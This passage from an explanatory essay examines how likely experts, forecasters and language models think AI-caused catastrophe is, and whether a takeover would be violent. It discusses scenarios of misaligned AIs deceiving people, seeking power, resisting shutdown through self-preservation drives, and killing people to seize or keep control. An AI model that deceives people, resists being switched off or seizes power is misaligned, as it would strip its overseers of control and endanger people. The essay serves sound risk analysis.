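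Even before the talk, the audience's answers were much higher than the researchers' median of 5%. People who attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably more worried than most. The added condition would also push answers up, as Kestin and Soares point out. Christiano's estimate of takeover also rises sharply if nobody tries to prevent one. Six of the seven answer ranges were above 5%, which may have made a higher answer seem normal.

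The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk or none. Some people may have raised their answers because they had just listened to a speaker who wanted them to worry, and who was one of the study's two authors. The result also can't show whether newcomers learned something true about AI or just found disaster easier to imagine after the talk.

### Asking language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the first version of the AI Impacts question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the researchers who answered it in 2023, the middle 90% fell between 0% and 70%.

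This agreement among two hundred models is weak evidence about the real risk, because they learned from much of the same text, possibly including the AI Impacts results. In 18% of their explanations, they referred to things like surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks their answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, adjusted by the training that shapes how models behave. More expensive models gave higher answers, from about 7% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest, but price is only a rough guide to ability.

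Kauk's prompt to the models also listed four possible causes of the catastrophe, which the researchers weren't shown. Each came with examples, such as bioterrorism, automated warfare and AIs that deceive people. Support theory predicts that such a list could raise the answer. Kauk varied the order of the causes but never left them out, so the study can't show whether the list had this effect. In 88% of answers, the models chose "rogue AI" as the main cause. That category includes AIs that deceive people as well as AIs that seek power, and choosing it doesn't indicate whether anyone dies.

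AI Impacts, Kestin and Soares, and Kauk did not ask separate questions about violent and bloodless takeovers. The December 2025 forum poll came closer, but it put its questions to the same few volunteers and didn't vary the wording. A direct test would randomly assign people to three groups and ask one for the probability of any takeover, one for a violent takeover and one for a bloodless takeover. Suppose the average answers were 20%, 15% and 12%. The violent and bloodless answers would add up to 27%, more than the 20% for any takeover. The violent share would be 75% if 15% were divided by 20%, but 56% if it were divided by 27%.

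## How far can these estimates be relied on?

Careful wording makes estimates easier to compare, but it can't make up for a lack of evidence. Weather forecasters can learn from their mistakes because they find out the next day whether it rained, but nobody has ever seen an AI takeover. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put his p(doom) at 10–20%, yet he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Christiano gave similar warnings about his own figures.

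AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* lists three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic: counting similar past events, calculating from a tested theory, or pointing to a record of accurate forecasts. The first two work for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and physics relates the energy of an impact to the damage, but neither works for AI.

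A good forecasting record is only weak evidence that someone can estimate the probability of very unlikely events. The essay compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who gives the same answers but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first could be 95% sure of scoring better. So success at forecasting elections can't show whether someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% should have said one in a million.

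This problem is smaller for the chance that a takeover would be violent, since few people who have estimated it put it near zero. A few dozen takeovers would be enough to show whether 30% or 90% was closer to the truth, but none has happened.

### A forecasting tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because results come in slowly and it is hard to find nearer events that reliably indicate the long-run outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around these problems with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants could earn bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for predicting each other's forecasts, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

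The 169 participants were 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. The Forecasting Research Institute defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100.

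| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction divided by catastrophe | 25% | 18% |

The experts thought a catastrophe nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction eight times as likely. But the last row, which is a division of the published medians, is similar for both groups. They seem to disagree much more about whether AI will cause a disaster than about how complete the disaster would be. (The match is only suggestive, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.)

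The question behind the 25% and 18% figures covers deaths from any use of AI, including by terrorists, and leaves out every takeover that kills fewer than about 800 million people, so neither figure is the probability that a takeover would be violent. The forecasts also depend on whether advanced AI arrives. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction when they had to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070.

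Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. Some participants blamed the format, in which they debated through written comments. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

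The experts may not have been typical of their fields either. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk. They may have better judgement in general, or only a better sense of what other people think.

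The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later, smaller project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical side at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out of 20. If they were right, events in the next few years won't resolve most of the disagreement.

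### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this result and AI's results on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

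But the experts weren't necessarily better forecasters overall, since the two groups were about equally accurate on questions within the experts' own fields. Both groups expected too much from green technology, the experts more so. The experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have done better on AI and worse on climate technology because they tended to expect fast change.

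Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on the long-term risks, so a reader can't settle the dispute by trusting whoever scored best. The median of everyone's forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, but individuals were no more accurate than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend.

Accuracy in forecasting benchmark results might not carry over to forecasting how violent an AI takeover would be. Benchmark forecasters can work from past scores, a trend and an agreed way to mark the answers. There are no past AI takeovers to extrapolate from, and the level of violence would depend on the AI's goals, how strong it is and whether people resist.

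It is also not obvious whether forecasters who underestimated AI should raise or lower their estimates of a violent takeover. Faster progress may make a takeover more likely, but it could also make one less violent if stronger AIs need less force, as Greenblatt and Denkenberger suggest.

The institute's more recent forecasts show how much depends on the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026, which again defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it could by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Someone who considered only these two scenarios and gave the fast one a 20% chance would arrive at

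0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

If the fast scenario had a 60% chance, the result would be 6.8%. Experts underestimated AI progress between 2022 and 2025, which is some reason to prefer the higher figure. But the forecasts cover mass death from any use of AI and don't separate out deaths from a takeover.

### Are there two camps?

If experience can't settle the matter, people may be relying on broader beliefs about what AI is. Severin Field looked for such beliefs in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Of the 111 who replied, two thirds were academics and about 9% were AI safety researchers.

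Field asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements and found two clusters of beliefs. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own tended to think that we could always switch off a misbehaving AI and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that people might not be able to control. They expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

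Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments, which may explain part of the difference. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the term. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

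The evidence for this is modest. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with thinking the risks overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts to read, and none changed opinions much, though a short text may be too little to test the idea. People who find the subject interesting may have been more likely to answer his email.

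None of the nine statements was about violence, but a respondent's cluster could affect their estimate of it. Someone who thinks AIs will always be tools doesn't believe AI will take over, so their estimate of what would happen if it did may be little more than a guess. One respondent thought the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than slow damage to society. That person could expect a catastrophe with very little fighting.

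Polls of p(doom) can also seem to show two camps, with many answers near zero, many high ones and few in between. This pattern can come from the ranges a poll offers. It is easiest to see with *log-odds*, a scale that spreads out very small and very large probabilities:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, 50% is 0, 10% is about −2.2, 1% is about −4.6 and 0.1% is about −6.9. Suppose people's answers follow a normal distribution in log-odds, with a single peak at −2.5 (about 8%) and a standard deviation of 5. A poll that sorts the answers into four ranges would then give these results.

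| Range offered | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 34% |
| 1% to 10% | 19% |
| 10% to 50% | 17% |
| Above 50% | 31% |

The poll seems to have found optimists and pessimists, but the number of peaks is a poor test of whether there are two camps, because it depends on the scale. In log-odds, the curve has one peak, and the lowest and highest ranges are large because they have no outer limit and collect everyone in the tails. On an ordinary percentage scale, the same answers pile up near 0% and 100%.

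The tournament's answers look more like a wide spread than two separate groups. A quarter of its AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median. The yearly risks in *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* imply that, excluding answers of exactly zero, one forecast in 20 was below about one in a million for the whole period to 2100. The institute chose the smaller project's participants for their disagreement, so the contrast there between 20% and 0.12% isn't evidence of two camps. Field's clusters are better evidence of camps, though beliefs can be correlated without anyone belonging firmly to one side.

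### Choosing a comparison

Forecasters often start from a *reference class*, a set of past events similar to the one they want to predict, then adjust for how the new case differs. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) applies this method to superhuman AI using six classes: the arrival of a much more capable species, other supposed threats of human extinction, the power of governments and companies, past inventions, existing AI systems, and defects in consumer products.

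Depending on how he combined them, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, and the share of humanity's current resources that AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%. He concludes that AI is likely to control much of the world in far more cases than it causes extinction. Dividing the first result by the second doesn't give a death rate, because the first is a probability and the second is mostly a share of resources.

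The range is wide partly because the estimate depends on how broadly the comparison class is defined. About half of all large animal species died out after humans arrived, so if humans are the right comparison, the starting estimate for extinction is 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven caused no extinctions, so the average for a great ape is 50% / 8, or about 6%. Averaged over 450 primate species, it is about 0.1%.

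For inventions, he counted categories of technology that people might reasonably have feared would end humanity. None has, but a few successes don't prove that the risk is zero. He started from a standard assumption that leaves the risk open, and after n harmless categories the estimate becomes

1 / (2 + 2n)

With nine categories, this gives 1/20, or 5%. He thinks 5% is more of an upper limit because it ignores everything else we know, such as how long humans have already survived.

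AI as Normal Technology objects that none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That is a serious objection to using them to estimate the probability of a takeover. It matters less when estimating how likely a takeover is to be violent, because that estimate assumes both have already happened. But forecasters still have to decide which past events a takeover would resemble.

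None of Freitas-Groff's classes consists of one group of people taking power from another, though conquests, coups and peaceful successions would be natural choices for a question about violence. With these three classes, the estimate could depend almost entirely on how they were weighted. Suppose, using invented figures, that mass killing accompanies 95% of conquests, 20% of coups and no peaceful successions. Equal weights would give a 38% chance of violence. Weights of 70% on conquest, 20% on coups and 10% on successions would give 71%, and swapping the weights for conquest and succession would give 14%. People also tend to call a transfer of power a conquest only if there was fighting, so which class a case belongs to depends partly on whether it was violent.

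In the comparison with other species, humans wiped out many large animals without a war, by hunting them and using their land. This is closer to Greenblatt's industrial expansion than to a violent seizure of power. The comparison with governments and companies is more like gradual disempowerment. Freitas-Groff considered measuring extinction in that class by the disappearance of minority languages, but left that measure out because much of the disappearance reflects absorption into a larger group.

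Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep offering the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are still more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Comparisons can probably do no more than that to help estimate how likely a takeover is to be violent.

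### When does the number matter?

Greenblatt thinks that moderate disagreements about how many people a takeover would kill shouldn't change what most people do. But Barnett makes the chance of violence part of his case against pausing AI development. He expects faster progress to save billions of lives through medical advances. He doubts that a pause would make a violent takeover much less likely, and thinks the risk is low enough to accept even if it would.

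Whether the number matters depends on the other numbers. Suppose a pause would cost 100 million lives by delaying new medicines, would prevent a quarter of takeovers, and that a violent takeover would kill four billion people. The lives it saves on average are

P(takeover) × 1/4 × P(violence given takeover) × 4 billion

The next table uses these invented figures.

| P(takeover) | Lives saved if violence is 25% likely | Lives saved if violence is 90% likely | Does a pause save more lives than it costs? |
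|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 million | 18 million | No |
| 20% | 50 million | 180 million | Only if violence is likely |
| 80% | 200 million | 720 million | Yes |

The chance of violence changes the answer only in the middle row, where the threshold is 50%. If Barnett is right that a pause would prevent hardly any takeovers, the 1/4 falls towards zero and the pause fails in every row.

The calculation counts only deaths, not the loss of human control that worries Greenblatt. If someone considers that loss as bad as three billion deaths, preventing a quarter of takeovers in the middle row is the equivalent of saving another 150 million lives, which is enough to justify the pause even if no takeover is violent. Barnett wouldn't count this loss if the transfer of power were lawful. He and Greenblatt may therefore disagree about a pause more because of what they value than because of how much violence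 they expect.

The chance of violence can also affect which safety work to support. Suppose one project would save 10% of the people who would otherwise die in violent takeovers, perhaps by stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment. Another would prevent 5% of all takeovers. If v is the chance of violence, and lives and control have the same values as before, the first project is worth 0.4v billion lives per expected takeover and the second is worth 0.2v + 0.15 billion. The first is better only if v is above 75%, so raising the estimate from 70% to 90% would change which project to choose, even though someone who works on preventing takeovers could ignore the difference between 25% and 70%.

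AI as Normal Technology argues that governments should disregard such figures and choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that the risk could also be high, so the policies should help in that case too. Governments can apply both tests without a precise estimate, and together the tests rule out many policies, perhaps including a long pause in AI development and making no preparations at all.

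### What an estimate has to state

A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noticed that Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, had given a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, while the superforecasters in the XPT, a forecasting tournament, gave 2.13% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If both figures were right, at most about 9% of takeovers would kill that many people. But the forecasts come from different people, and Samotsvety's was conditional on no earlier catastrophe. They also cover different events, since Samotsvety forecast only whether AI would take power and the superforecasters forecast only deaths.

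To be usable, an estimate of violence needs a definition of takeover that makes clear whether lawful transfers of power count, and a minimum number of deaths for a takeover to be considered violent. It needs stated assumptions, such as that AGI exists or that a takeover happens. It also needs a time span, because Greenblatt counts extinctions up to 300 years after a takeover, while the tournament counted deaths within five years. Deaths caused by AIs killing people to gain or keep power also need to be separated from later deaths caused by AI-run industry.

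For example, a forecaster might say, "If misaligned AIs seize effectively all power by 2100, other than by lawful trade, there is a 40% chance that they kill at least 80 million people to seize or secure that power, counting deaths up to five years after they succeed." The 40% could still be a wild guess. But a second forecaster who said 80% would be disagreeing about the same event, and the two could then ask whether they differ about the AIs' strength, the AIs' goals or how people would respond.
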